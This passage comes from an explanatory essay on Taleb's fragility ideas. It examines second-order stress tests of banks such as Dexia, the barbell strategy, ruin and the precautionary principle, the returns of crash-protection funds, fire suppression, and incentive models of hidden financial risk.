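| Bank A | $3 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Bank B | $2 billion | $4 billion | $9 billion | $5.5 billion |

The banks look identical after a 15 percent fall, and Bank B looks safer after a 10 percent fall, but the recalculation shows that Bank B's losses are accelerating. Taleb and Douady recommend repeating the exercise with falls of 25 and 30 percent, because a bank can hide risk just beyond whatever level its supervisor chooses.

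This curvature is likely in finance because a very large sale pushes down the price the seller receives. Falling prices can also force a bank to sell to meet its capital requirements, which lowers prices further and forces more sales. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up unauthorised bets of about €49 billion on share indices. The bank sold them within three days and lost €6.4 billion. Taleb and colleagues argue that ten sales of a tenth the size, spread over weeks or months, would have cost much less in total. The case also shows a limit of the test, since Société Générale could not have run it on a position it did not know it had.

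### Dexia

Taleb and Douady's example of a failed stress test is Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that specialised in lending to local governments. They write that it fell into distress "a few days" after passing easily, but the gap was longer. The European Banking Authority published its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) on 15 July 2011, and City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt* puts Dexia's near-collapse less than 12 weeks later.

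Dexia had easily passed the stress test, which required a core tier 1 ratio (a bank's highest-quality capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets) of at least 5 percent. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011), Dexia's ratio would fall only from 12.1 to 10.4 percent in the adverse scenario. That scenario included a recession and some losses on government bonds, but no default by a European government.

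Dexia ran out of cash. The Cour des comptes' *Dexia* (2013), a report by the French national audit court, describes how the bank lost €22 billion of unsecured short-term funding in the summer of 2011 merely because its credit rating might be lowered. Dexia also held interest-rate swaps, contracts that exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. They protected it against rising rates but not falling ones, as a speaker for the bank later explained to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. When frightened investors moved their money into German government bonds, long-term rates fell and Dexia had to deposit more collateral with the other parties to its swaps. By early October the deposits exceeded €46 billion. Michel Barnier, the EU commissioner responsible for financial markets, said that month that the problem was liquidity more than solvency, as Agence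 Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reported.

The second-order test probably would not have caught this. Running the 2011 scenario with a slightly milder and a slightly harsher recession would have produced two more capital ratios, but the danger was in funding. A version that tracked collateral would have done little better. The Cour des comptes reports that each fall of 0.10 percentage points in rates required another €1.2 billion of collateral, and that this was still true at the end of 2012, so the response was close to linear. Falls of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points would have required about €6 billion, €12 billion and €18 billion, which gives an $S$ of zero. The linear response was still fatal because Dexia had a limited stock of securities to pledge.

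Taleb and Douady's preliminary check would have been more useful. Dexia's need for cash was extremely sensitive to long-term rates, and the audit court found that the group's financial management had not allowed for a fall in those rates. Dexia is therefore good evidence that a bank can pass a stress test while carrying a fatal risk, and that analysts should vary every parameter that matters, but it isn't evidence that measuring curvature finds such risks.

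### The IMF working paper

The working paper, which carries the usual notice that it does not represent the IMF's views, contains the most detailed application of the test. Taleb and colleagues started with a stress test of 12 large, unnamed American banks. The scenario was almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016, which would leave output 10 percentage points below the forecast. They estimated the probability of this scenario at about 4 percent, based on the record of advanced countries since 1980. The outcome they measured was each bank's tier 1 capital ratio, a somewhat broader measure of capital than the one in the European test.

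They then moved economic growth, growth in lending, credit losses, trading income and other income separately by one and two mean deviations in each direction, and finally moved lending, credit losses and other income together. The mean deviation is the average distance of past values from their average. For the first bank, the ratio was 1.639 percent in the central scenario, 0.373 percent with economic growth one mean deviation worse, and 2.835 percent with it one mean deviation better. The average of the worse and better cases is 1.604 percent, so $S$ is −0.035 percentage points, which indicates slight fragility.

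The combined shocks produced much larger effects. The table gives results for five of the banks, in percentage points of the capital ratio:

| Bank | Change in the central stress scenario | Further change, all three drivers one mean deviation worse | Further change, all three one mean deviation better | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −13.65 | −10.24 | +6.17 | −2.04 |
| 3 | −8.48 | −7.58 | +3.38 | −2.10 |
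| 4 | −2.82 | −4.45 | +2.43 | −1.01 |
| 6 | −15.07 | −1.35 | +1.03 | −0.16 |
| 9 | +2.27 | −1.01 | +1.00 | −0.00 |

The ordinary stress test would rate Bank 6 as one of the weakest and Bank 4 as fairly safe. The second-order test reverses their order. Bank 4 has much more to lose from a scenario slightly worse than the one its examiners chose, while Bank 6 is in a terrible position that deteriorates at a nearly constant rate. $S$ cannot replace the ordinary result. Bank 11, for example, had the fourth-largest fall in capital of the twelve but was slightly antifragile to changes in growth. Taleb and colleagues explain that a bank's assets can shrink under stress, which reduces the capital it needs.

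The working paper describes the rankings from the two kinds of test as generally consistent, with several exceptions, but its figures suggest a weaker relation. The rank correlation between the stress test and the combined shocks is about 0.15, where 1 means the orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The new ranking might contain valuable information that the old one lacks, or it might be mostly noise. The paper offers no way to tell, because it does not compare either ranking with what later happened to the banks.

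Moving several parameters at once can reveal much more curvature than moving each one separately. For shocks of two mean deviations, Bank 2 scores −0.33 on lending, −0.36 on credit losses and −2.16 on other income, a total of −2.9, but it scores −12.3 when all three move together. A supervisor who varied one parameter at a time would have missed about three quarters of the curvature.

Some of this curvature comes from the model's assumptions. Taleb and colleagues assumed that a bank's borrowing costs rise faster as its capital falls, and that struggling banks lend less, which weakens the economy further. Both are plausible, but the test can only show the consequences of such assumptions. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that a curved result may reflect something real or a fault in the model that needs correcting.

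They also applied the test to the public debt of seven advanced economies. The central scenario cut growth by two percentage points a year for five years, which raised net debt by between 13.5 and 34.5 percent of GDP. All seven countries turned out to be fragile. In Country G, growth two mean deviations worse than in the central scenario added another 80.1 percentage points of debt, while growth two mean deviations better removed only 63.1. These two changes average to an increase of 8.5 points, compared with 1.1 for Country A, although Country A's debt rose more in the central scenario.

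These results depend on governments taking no corrective action and paying the same interest rate however large their debts become. Corrective action would reduce the fragility, but rising interest rates would increase it, perhaps greatly, since the debt spirals that Taleb and colleagues warn about arise when lenders charge heavily indebted governments higher rates.

The choice of step size also qualifies the claim that the test needs no statistics. Taleb and colleagues based each country's step on its mean deviation, which they estimated from its growth between 1981 and 2010. For a smooth curve, doubling the step multiplies $S$ by about four, so a country with calm growth gets a smaller step and a much smaller score than an equally curved country with turbulent growth. A ranking by the size of $S$ therefore depends on history, though its sign may not.

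### Where the test fails

Taleb and Douady concede that their method cannot detect a random variable that the model leaves out, such as the possibility that an option's seller will default. They think this matters less than it might seem, because modellers usually include too many variables rather than too few. In the examples from 2008 and 2011, however, the buyers of AIG's insurance on mortgage securities left out AIG's own solvency, and Dexia's examiners left out its access to cash.

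The test also misses any jump beyond the range tried. Suppose a bank loses $1 billion for every 5 percent fall in share prices, until a 30 percent fall causes its lenders to withdraw and the bank fails. Testing at 10, 15 and 20 percent gives an $S$ of exactly zero. The remedy is to try wider ranges, but deciding how wide requires a judgement about how bad things could get, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary. Taleb and colleagues admit that there is "no obvious procedure" for deciding when to stop, and say that nobody running the test should pretend to know the full shape of the response.

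The test can mislead if the curvature changes direction. Suppose a bank would lose $2 billion, $5 billion, $6 billion and $14 billion when share prices fall by 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent. Centred on 15 percent, the test compares the average of the losses at 10 and 20 percent, $4 billion, with the $5 billion loss at 15 percent, so the bank appears to benefit from variation. Centred on 20 percent, the average is $9.5 billion against a loss of $6 billion, so the bank appears fragile. Taleb and Douady advise checking that the result keeps its sign as the step grows. This would reveal the problem here, but would miss a change in curvature beyond the widest step.

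The probability version has a similar difficulty, which Taleb and Douady call "paradoxical effects". As a distribution spreads out, its far tail may first grow and then shrink, or the reverse, and the measured fragility can then be dangerously low. They show that certain regularity conditions rule this out, for example that the true distribution is wider than the assumed one at every point, or narrower at every point. Checking such a condition requires knowing something about the true distribution.

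A clearly bad score is much more informative than a good one. Accelerating losses are a warning even if the model is crude, unless the model's errors produce the acceleration. A score of zero means only that nobody found acceleration in the parameters and range examined.

### Does it outperform other methods?

In the 2012 version of their paper, Taleb and Douady state that the test outperforms all other commonly used measures of risk, including stress tests. They dismiss value-at-risk as "totally ineffective" and say it needs no further discussion. They support this with arguments and the example of Dexia, but they do not compare the methods on the same data. In the abstract of a later version, they make the milder claim that the test improves on stress testing and avoids the flaws of value-at-risk. No later study appears to have compared the methods on the same data.

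Taleb and colleagues present the new test as an addition to stress tests, since it consists of running the existing test at least twice more. Value-at-risk serves a different purpose. A paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta disputes Taleb's view that the whole value-at-risk enterprise was wrongheaded, but describes its methods as measures of short-term volatility. A trading desk may need such a measure for ordinary days even though it is of little use for a crash.

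A fair trial would take banks' positions from before a crisis, score them by each method, and see which method best predicted which banks later failed. Regulators are better placed to do this than academics, because the calculation requires each bank's detailed positions and a model of how those positions would respond, and banks do not normally publish either.

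## Using antifragility against rare disasters

An antifragile position benefits from variability while limiting extreme losses, which suggests how to respond to accelerating losses in a portfolio, a bank or a city. The first step is to cap the worst loss, because anyone wiped out by a disaster cannot collect later gains. The second is to keep or buy cheap chances of a large gain.

### The barbell

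Taleb's usual recipe for doing both is the barbell strategy, which combines a large holding of very safe assets with a small holding of very risky ones and avoids the middle. Suppose a saver with $100,000 puts $80,000 into short-term government debt and $20,000 into twenty bets of $1,000 each, such as small stakes in new companies. No bet can lose more than its stake. If the risky part returns $R$ dollars for every dollar put in, then, ignoring interest, the whole portfolio is worth

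$$W = 80{,}000 + 20{,}000\,R, \qquad R \ge 0$$

$W$ cannot fall below $80,000, so the worst loss is 20 percent whether returns on the bets follow a bell curve, a power law or an unknown distribution. If nineteen bets fail and one returns forty times its stake, the saver ends up with $120,000. A neighbour who puts all $100,000 into a medium-risk fund may also expect never to lose more than 20 percent, but that expectation depends on a probability estimate that a single crash can prove wrong.

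Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, derive the barbell in another way. They start with a manager who must keep extreme losses within set limits and knows little else about future returns. They represent that ignorance by choosing the distribution with the highest entropy, the one that assumes the least beyond those limits, and get a barbell-shaped payoff. This explains why a cautious manager who knows little about returns might choose a barbell, but it doesn't show that barbells earn more than other portfolios.

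The 20 percent cap on losses holds only if the safe assets are really safe. This excludes the bonds of a government that may default, and inflation can erode even sound bonds. The saver must also not borrow to bet or sell options, since either can lose more than the stake. The cap also covers only one round of bets. If every bet fails and the saver moves money out of the safe part to restore the 80/20 split, $100,000 shrinks to $51,200 after three such rounds and to about $10,700 after ten. Refilling the risky part only from interest and past winnings avoids this, but leaves little to bet with after a run of failures.

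A floor on losses also doesn't make the bets worthwhile, since capped bets can still lose money on average. Someone can cap a loss without estimating any probabilities, but needs at least rough estimates to judge whether a chance of gain is worth its price.

### Ruin and repeated risks

Ruin is a loss that ends the game, such as a gambler's last dollar or the death of a species. If the chance of ruin is $p$ each year and the years are independent, the chance of ruin at some point in $n$ years is

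$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Yearly chance of ruin | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Average returns hide the risk of ruin. An investment that gained 10 percent in 99 years out of 100 and lost everything in the other would have an average return of 8.9 percent a year, which looks excellent. If a large number of people held it for a century, their average wealth would grow about 5,000-fold, but 63 percent of them would have nothing. The other 37 percent would have multiplied their money almost 14,000 times, which accounts for the whole average. A single investor who held it for the century would get one of these two outcomes, not the group's average.

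In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". Someone who repeatedly accepts a tiny risk of ruin, each time as a one-off, will eventually be ruined with probability 1.

The theorem holds only if the risk doesn't shrink too fast. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the chance of ever being ruined is just under 2 percent. The number of repetitions also matters. A person who takes a risk of 1 in 10,000 every year for 80 years has a 0.8 percent chance of dying from it, which many people would accept to drive a car. Taleb and colleagues leave such choices to individuals. They are concerned with societies, which have no natural lifespan and may repeat a risk indefinitely.

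### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially dangerous action. Under the 2014 version, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe global harm to public health or the environment without scientific near-certainty that it is safe. Taleb and colleagues restrict this rule to irreversible harm that can spread through the whole system. They would judge other risks by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which multiplies each gain and loss by its probability and compares the totals.

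"The Precautionary Principle" (Taleb et al., 2014) argues that cost-benefit analysis breaks down when ruin is possible. The paper measures harm as the amount of destruction multiplied by how long it lasts. Destruction that lasts forever is therefore infinitely harmful, and even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Waiting for evidence doesn't help either, because the first evidence would come only once the ruin had happened.

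Doubt about a scientific model is therefore a reason for more caution, though many people would take it as a reason for less. Someone who distrusts climate models should expect a wider range of possible outcomes, which makes extreme ones more likely. If the distribution of outcomes has thin tails, the extra uncertainty might raise the chance of ruin from $10^{-40}$ to $10^{-30}$, which is still negligible. With fat tails, the chance is much larger to begin with, so the increase matters.

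Taleb and colleagues treat their two test cases, nuclear energy and genetically modified crops, differently. A nuclear accident can do terrible damage, but the damage is mostly local and scientists have studied it extensively, so they would allow nuclear energy in small quantities after weighing its costs and benefits. They would apply the precautionary principle to very large quantities. They would severely limit genetically modified crops even in small amounts, because the plants can spread and crossbreed with wild relatives, and nobody can then recall them. In 2014, modified varieties already made up almost 90 percent of corn and 94 percent of soybeans in the United States.

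They also reject the common reply that farmers have always altered crops by selective breeding. They argue that a harmful variety in traditional farming died out locally before it could spread, whereas a company can plant an engineered one across a continent within a few years.

Critics worry that the precautionary principle will stop people from taking reasonable risks. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, went further in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, since both acting and not acting carry risks. Taleb and colleagues answer the charge of overreach by limiting the principle to irreversible global harm. But Sunstein's problem remains in their own calculation. Refusing a new crop also carries some tiny chance of catastrophe, for instance if a plant disease destroys the older varieties and the modified one would have resisted it.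 If any chance of ruin counts as infinite harm, the calculation can't rank the two options. The sensible rule would be to choose the option with the smaller chance of ruin, but that means comparing probabilities.

Taleb and colleagues argue that life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years, so the risk from natural processes must be practically zero. This is a good reason to be more suspicious of novel things than of old ones. It helps less in choosing between genetically modified crops and modern conventional farming, which is also recent, and which they consider dangerous because it plants single crops over huge areas.

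Their case against modified crops also concludes too quickly that a gene that can spread could cause ruin. A gene could spread to every cornfield in the world and do little harm. Because it can't be recalled, there is a strong reason to demand more testing before release. But the principle as they define it applies only where there is a plausible route to irreversible global destruction, and for most modified crops they give only a general argument that unknown effects might combine to cause it.

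### Is crash insurance overpriced?

Financial markets are a better place to measure the cost of protection, because people buy and sell it there every day. The usual instrument is a put option far out of the money, which gives its holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price well below today's. It expires worthless in most months but pays a large sum in a crash.

Antti Ilmanen of AQR, an American investment firm, surveyed the research in *Do Financial Markets Reward Buying or Selling Insurance and Lottery Tickets?* (2012). He found that selling financial insurance against rare disasters had been profitable in the long run, while buying it had given poor returns. He gave two explanations. Investors dislike assets that lose money in bad times, so they demand a reward for holding them and overpay for assets that gain in bad times. People also tend to give too much weight to small probabilities,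 as Kahneman and Tversky had argued.

In a 2013 letter to the *Financial Analysts Journal*, Taleb replied that Ilmanen had left out the two most important events. Ilmanen's data on option trading began after the stock market crash of October 1987, and his examples did not include bank loans, which resemble selling insurance because the bank earns a little interest for years and then loses heavily when many borrowers default together. The International Monetary Fund estimated the losses of 2008 at more than $5 trillion, which Taleb thought would cancel every gain anyone had ever made from selling protection against tail events.

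Taleb calculated that an option 20 standard deviations out of the money would return 230,000 times its daily loss of value if a move of that size happened. At 250 trading days a year, one such move would cover 920 years of those losses. A few decades of calm therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the option was too expensive, and Taleb thought that more than 2,000 years of data would be needed to call selling it safe.

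An option 12 standard deviations out of the money returns 5,000 times its daily loss, which by the same arithmetic covers only 20 years of those losses. Several decades of data do help judge whether that price is fair, although one crash more or less would still change the answer.

Taleb added that an option can pay off before any crash happens. If traders start to expect shares to swing four times as widely, an option that was 15 standard deviations out of the money is now only 3.75 standard deviations out, and its price rises about 3,300-fold. The seller must then put up more money immediately. This is how the speculator Victor Niederhoffer went bust, even though the options that ruined his fund expired worthless a few weeks later.

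Ilmanen answered that the available option indices all started a few years after 1987. Academic studies that did include the crash still found deeply negative long-run returns for buyers of far out-of-the-money index options. A sample containing both 1987 and 2008 might even exaggerate how common crashes are. He denied advising anyone to sell insurance, since the sellers' losses come at the worst possible time, and he asked at what price Taleb would consider an option a bad deal. He added that if buyers could expect to profit in the long run, they should worry about whether the sellers could pay.

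Ilmanen has the stronger case on ordinary index options. The studies he cites include the event that Taleb accused him of omitting, and Taleb cited no long-run record showing that buyers profit. Taleb is right that no record can settle the price of the most extreme options, but he therefore cannot show that they are cheap. This matters for the second half of the advice, because someone who buys chances of a large gain without knowing a fair price may keep paying for the barbell's risky end indefinitely.

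### The record of crash-protection funds

Universa Investments, a Miami firm that Taleb advises, sells protection of this kind. Bloomberg's *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March* (2020) cites a letter to the firm's investors that reported a return of 3,612 percent for March 2020, when the pandemic reached the markets. Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* (2023) explains that the percentage refers to the sum needed to buy the options that month. That sum was much smaller than the roughly $6 billion that Universa stated as its assets, on which the same return would have been a profit of $217 billion.

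Universa's chief operating officer gave Bloomberg an example in which a client spends $5 million to protect $1 billion of shares. A 4,000 percent return turns the $5 million into $205 million. The client withdraws $200 million and loses the remaining $5 million in the recovery, for a profit of $195 million, or 19.5 percent of the protected shares. American shares fell 34 percent between 19 February and 23 March 2020, so this hedge would have offset more than half of the loss at the bottom of the market.

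Universa puts the average cost of its protection at about 1.7 percent of the protected portfolio a year, according to someone who heard its sales pitch. In its January 2023 letter, the firm said that a portfolio with 98 percent in the S&P 500 and 2 percent in Universa would have grown by 11.8 percent a year over the firm's 15 years, compared with 9.6 percent for the index alone. At those rates, $1 grows over 15 years to $5.33 with the hedge and $3.96 without it.

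Insurance that loses money on average can still leave an investor with more wealth in the long run because of compounding. Suppose shares halve in one year out of twenty, and each year an investor puts 2 percent of the portfolio into a hedge that pays 15 times its cost in the crash and nothing otherwise. Over twenty years the investor pays twenty premiums and gets back fifteen, a loss of a quarter. But in the crash year the hedged portfolio falls to 79 percent of its value and the unhedged one to 50 percent, so the hedged investor comes out 58 percent ahead. The other nineteen years of premiums use up most of that lead, but the hedged portfolio still finishes about 8 percent larger. If the crash comes once in thirty years, the hedged portfolio finishes 12 percent smaller. Whether the hedge helps therefore depends on how often crashes happen, which nobody knows.

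Universa's figure also assumes that the client adds money to the hedge or takes money out every quarter. A letter to another client gave a noticeably lower return for the hedge. The period began just before the 2008 crisis and included the 2020 crash, so a client who joined in 2009 and left in 2019 would have done much worse.

Other crash-protection funds have done worse. AQR's *Should Your Portfolio Protection Work Fast or Slow?* (2022) uses an index of such funds that lost money between January 2008 and September 2022. The funds did very well in the sudden crash of 2020 but poorly in the slow decline of 2022. In the first nine months of 2022, a standard strategy of holding the S&P 500 and buying puts lost 20.8 percent, with the puts offsetting only 3.9 percentage points of the fall. An index of trend-following funds, which buy whatever has been rising and sell whatever has been falling,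 gained 35.6 percent. AQR recommends trend-following over options and has a business interest in doing so, but the index's record is public.

The Cambria Tail Risk ETF, which anyone can buy on an exchange, holds mostly ten-year US government bonds plus a small amount of put options on the S&P 500. Cambria (2025) reports that the fund gained 5.74 percent in 2025 but lost 6.84 percent a year from its launch in April 2017 to the end of 2025, or 46 percent in total. Trackinsight's *Cambria Tail Risk ETF* shows that it fell a further 10.5 percent by 1 December 2026. Someone who invested $10,000 at the launch would have a little under $5,000 left. Part of the loss came from the bonds, which fell sharply when interest rates rose in 2022. The fund is meant to be held alongside a large holding of shares, which rose strongly over the same years.

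Universa did well again in April 2025, when American tariffs unsettled the markets. Hedgeweek's *Black swan hedge fund Universa up 100% amid April volatility, says allocator* (2025) cites a Reuters report, sourced to one of the fund's investors, that the fund returned 100 percent on capital that month. This return is again on the small sum at stake, not on the shares it protected.

The most useful comparison is between buying crash protection and simply taking less risk. The index company MSCI simulated several crash-protection strategies and found that they lagged portfolios with fewer risky assets unless the investor timed the purchases very well. By contrast, Dubach's *Long Volatility Premium* describes a 2025 paper by Patrick Causley of One River Asset Management in which a carefully constructed programme of buying options both raised total returns and lowered risk. Most of the favourable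 figures come from firms that sell protection, many of the unfavourable ones come from a competitor, and Universa's full results are not public. On the available evidence, an ordinary buyer should expect crash insurance to cost money over most periods. That may still be a reasonable price for someone who would otherwise have to sell shares at the bottom, but such a person could also limit losses by keeping more money in safe assets, as in the large end of the barbell.

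### Do suppressed small fires become large ones?

Taleb's claim that complex systems weaken without stressors implies that preventing small shocks can be dangerous. In a forest, for example, putting out a small fire leaves dead wood and undergrowth on the ground, which can feed a larger fire later.

*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this build-up of fuel from a second effect, which it calls the suppression bias. Firefighters can easily put out mild fires but can do little about the most intense ones, so the fires that escape are mostly extreme. This effect is immediate and does not require extra fuel.

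Real landscapes without any firefighting hardly exist, so Kreider and colleagues simulated fires in conditions typical of western North American forests. They ran each fire with the same weather, fuel and terrain under five policies, from no suppression to the maximum possible. They repeated this across a range of dryness and a range of fuel loads, each corresponding to 240 years of change at recent or projected rates, with 5 million fires for each range.

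Maximum fire suppression more than doubled the share of each fire that burned at high severity, compared with no suppression. It raised average severity about as much as a century of climate change or a century of fuel accumulation. As conditions became drier, the area burned doubled every 14 years with maximum suppression and every 39 years without it. The largest 1 percent of fires accounted for 91 percent of the area burned with maximum suppression and 4 percent without it. In the United States, they actually account for 98 percent.

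By the usual definition, suppression made fire sizes fat-tailed, but mainly by removing small fires rather than by making any particular fire larger. Suppression still reduced the total area burned, and the faster growth in burned area started from a much smaller area. Similarly, a hospital that cures most of its mild cases will have sicker remaining patients on average, which is no reason to stop treating mild cases.

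The simulation doesn't test whether suppressing fires makes later ones worse, because Kreider and colleagues modelled each fire as unaffected by earlier ones. They treat the build-up of fuel under suppression as well established from earlier research, and they think including it would have made suppression look worse.

*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports a less worrying result from a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes. Strong active firefighting reduced the area burned by up to about 89 percent and also reduced the share burned by large fires. A weaker policy, in which firefighters only took advantage of favourable opportunities, reduced the area by about 10 percent. Much of the disagreement is probably about whether firefighters can stop the largest fires. Kreider and colleagues assume that they almost never can in extreme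 weather, which almost guarantees that damage will be concentrated in a few huge fires.

The evidence from fire suppression supports a narrower claim than Taleb's. Preventing small shocks leads to larger ones where something accumulates in the meantime, such as dead wood in a forest. Putting out every pan fire in a kitchen has no such effect, because it doesn't make the kitchen more flammable. Where fuel does build up, the remedy resembles the barbell because it accepts many small losses to limit the largest. Kreider and colleagues simulated letting mild fires burn while fighting the more intense ones, and found that the share burned at high severity fell by about 16 percent compared with no suppression. They recognise that this is often impractical near towns and would expose people to light smoke more often.

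### When a disaster has no upside

Holders of put options can gain from a market crash because the world continues afterwards and somebody else pays them. Humanity as a whole cannot gain in this way from a nuclear war or a global crop failure. Nor can a society protect 80 percent of its atmosphere and take risks with the rest, as an investor can with savings. Antifragility's potential for gain doesn't apply to such events, so the choice is between avoiding the danger and becoming robust to it, for example with grain stores or spare hospital beds.

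The separation between the barbell's parts stops a loss in one from reaching the other, and the same principle can be applied to disasters. Taleb and colleagues point out that in nature, oceans, deserts and mountains keep most disasters local, and they warn that global trade and travel have removed many of these barriers. Restoring some of them would make the worst outcome less severe without requiring an estimate of its probability, but it would also give up some of the gains from trade.

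Gains from a disaster may come at someone else's expense. The money Universa's clients made from options in March 2020 came from the sellers of those options. The hedge did not reduce the losses from the pandemic, though it may have kept some clients from panic selling and pushing share prices down further. Whether such hedges make the financial system safer depends on who sells them. A pension fund with plenty of spare cash can absorb the loss, but if the seller is a bank that the government has to rescue, taxpayers end up paying for the clients' gains.

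## Why people who keep gains and pass on losses take hidden risks

Taleb and Sandis use a small model to work out what an agent who shares in the gains but not the losses would choose.

### What the agent earns

An agent invests a principal's money over a series of periods, each good or bad. Let $F$ be the chance of a good period, $G$ the average gain in a good period and $g$ the agent's share of that gain. The agent collects this share after each good period. After the first bad period, the principal dismisses the agent, who pays nothing back.

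To earn anything in period $i$, the agent needs a good result in that period and in every earlier one. If the periods are independent, the probability of this is $F^i$. Over a long series, the agent therefore expects

$$g\,G\,(F + F^2 + F^3 + \cdots) = g\,G\,\frac{F}{1-F}$$

The fraction is the average number of good periods before the first bad one, which is 9 if $F$ is 0.9 and 99 if $F$ is 0.99. The formula does not include the size of the loss.

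Suppose the agent keeps 20 percent of gains, which Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, give as the most common bonus in hedge funds, and has two bets to choose from:

| | Sound bet | Hidden bet |
|---|---|---|
| Good period | gain of 2, probability 0.6 | gain of 1, probability 0.99 |
| Bad period | loss of 1, probability 0.4 | loss of 150, probability 0.01 |
| Average result per period | +0.8 | −0.51 |
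| Good periods expected before the first bad one | 1.5 | 99 |
| Agent's expected pay | 0.6 | 19.8 |
| Principal's expected total, after paying the agent | +1.4 | −70.8 |

The agent's expected gain is 33 times as large from the bet that loses the principal's money, and it would not change if the rare loss were 15,000 instead of 150, because the principal bears that loss.

The agent also earns much more by making the loss rarer than by making the gain larger. Raising the gain by a tenth raises the agent's expected pay by a tenth, while cutting the chance of a bad period from 1 percent to half a percent doubles that pay. If the loss also doubles, to 300, the principal's average result hardly changes, but the agent's expected pay rises to 39.8.

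Ninety-nine good years would outlast any career, but the agent prefers the hidden bet over shorter horizons too. Over 20 periods, the agent expects to earn 3.6 from the hidden bet and 0.6 from the sound one. There is an 82 percent chance that the big loss doesn't occur in any of those periods.

Taleb and Sandis see the same asymmetry in large companies. They write that between 2000 and 2010, American shareholders lost up to $2 trillion compared with holding cash, while managers received more than $400 billion in pay. Managers can therefore do well when owners do badly, but these totals don't show that managers took hidden risks, because share prices started the decade near the peak of a bubble.

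### How to manufacture a good record

The model assumes that an agent can find bets with a very high $F$. Foster and Young prove that this is easy in financial markets. A manager with no skill can match the returns of any skilled manager for years by selling options.

Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund wants to beat a safe investment by 5 percent this year. The manager sells options that will pay their buyers a total of $105 million if share prices fall below a certain level, and nothing otherwise. If the level is low enough that traders put the chance of this at just under 5 percent, the buyers pay about $5 million for the options. The fund now holds $105 million, enough to meet its obligation. The manager reports an excess return of 5 percent if share prices stay above the level, but the fund loses all its money to the buyers if they fall below it.

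The chance of disaster is at most $1 - 1/1.05$, or 4.8 percent, in any one year, so the chance of getting through ten years is at least $1/1.05^{10}$, or 61 percent. With a fee of 2 percent of assets plus 20 percent of the excess return, the manager earns about $3 million in the first successful year. Before fees, investors would break even on average compared with the safe investment, so this strategy need not lose money, unlike the hidden bet in the table.

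Foster and Young add that the manager need not be dishonest. A lucky manager who sincerely believes they can outsmart the market will also want to maximise fees by taking large risks, leaving investors in much the same position.

### More money after every success

Good results also attract more money, so Taleb and Sandis let the sum at stake grow after each success. If it grows at a rate $r$, it is $e^{ir}$ times as large in period $i$, and the agent's expected pay over 20 periods is $gG$ multiplied by

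$$\sum_{i=1}^{20} F^i e^{ir}$$

With $F$ at 0.9, the sum is 7.9 without growth, 18.9 if $r$ is 0.1, and 272 if $r$ is 0.3, which corresponds to about 35 percent more money after each success. These figures differ from those in Taleb and Sandis's table because their formula leaves out agents who get through all 20 periods without a failure, and it counts an agent's early successes as if the amount at stake had already reached its final size.

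Much of the 272 comes from a few lucky agents. Only 12 percent survive all 20 periods, but by then they manage about 400 times the original sum.

When the stake grows over time, the principal bears the loss when the most money is at stake. Suppose a fair bet gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 9 with probability 0.1. If the stake stays the same and the loss comes in the tenth period, it cancels the nine earlier gains. If the stake in period $t$ is instead $e^{rt}$, with $r = 0.3$, the nine gains add up to about 54 and the loss is about 181.

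Taleb and Sandis give the example of IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender that failed in July 2008. They say its risks grew while it had no losses, until it collapsed. Their chart shows IndyMac's annual income, not its risks, according to the caption in Taleb's *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects*, his testimony to a committee of the US Congress. The income was positive for years and then turned into one very large loss.

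The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) gives better evidence that the risks grew. IndyMac's assets rose from nearly $5 billion in mid-2000 to over $30 billion in early 2008, and its yearly lending rose from about $10 billion in 2000 to $90 billion in 2006. It often lent without checking borrowers' incomes. It also offered mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due, and an IndyMac official said that 75 percent of the borrowers who took them in 2006 were making only the minimum payment. Its managers noticed in 2004 that house prices might fall, but its loss reserves kept shrinking as a share of its loans until 2007.

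IndyMac made its profits by selling its loans to investors. When investors stopped buying in late 2007, it had $10.7 billion of loans it could not sell. The inspector general found that supervisors had taken growth and profit as evidence of capable management and had kept IndyMac's rating high until early 2008. IndyMac's failure cost the government's deposit insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion.

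The supervisors thus made the same mistake as the principal in the model, who judges an agent by past results. The case is weaker evidence about motives, because managers who honestly expected house prices to hold up could have produced the same record.

### Why a good record proves little

If losses follow a power law, one can calculate how many results look better than the true average. With an exponent of $\alpha$ and a smallest possible loss of 1, the average loss is $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$ and the chance of a loss larger than $x$ is $x^{-\alpha}$. The share of better results is therefore

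$$1 - \left(\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\right)^{\alpha}$$

For the 80/20 pattern, with an exponent of about 1.15, this gives a share of 90.4 percent. The share is 75 percent for an exponent of 2 and 50 percent for a bell curve. The formula printed in Taleb and Sandis's paper is missing the outer exponent.

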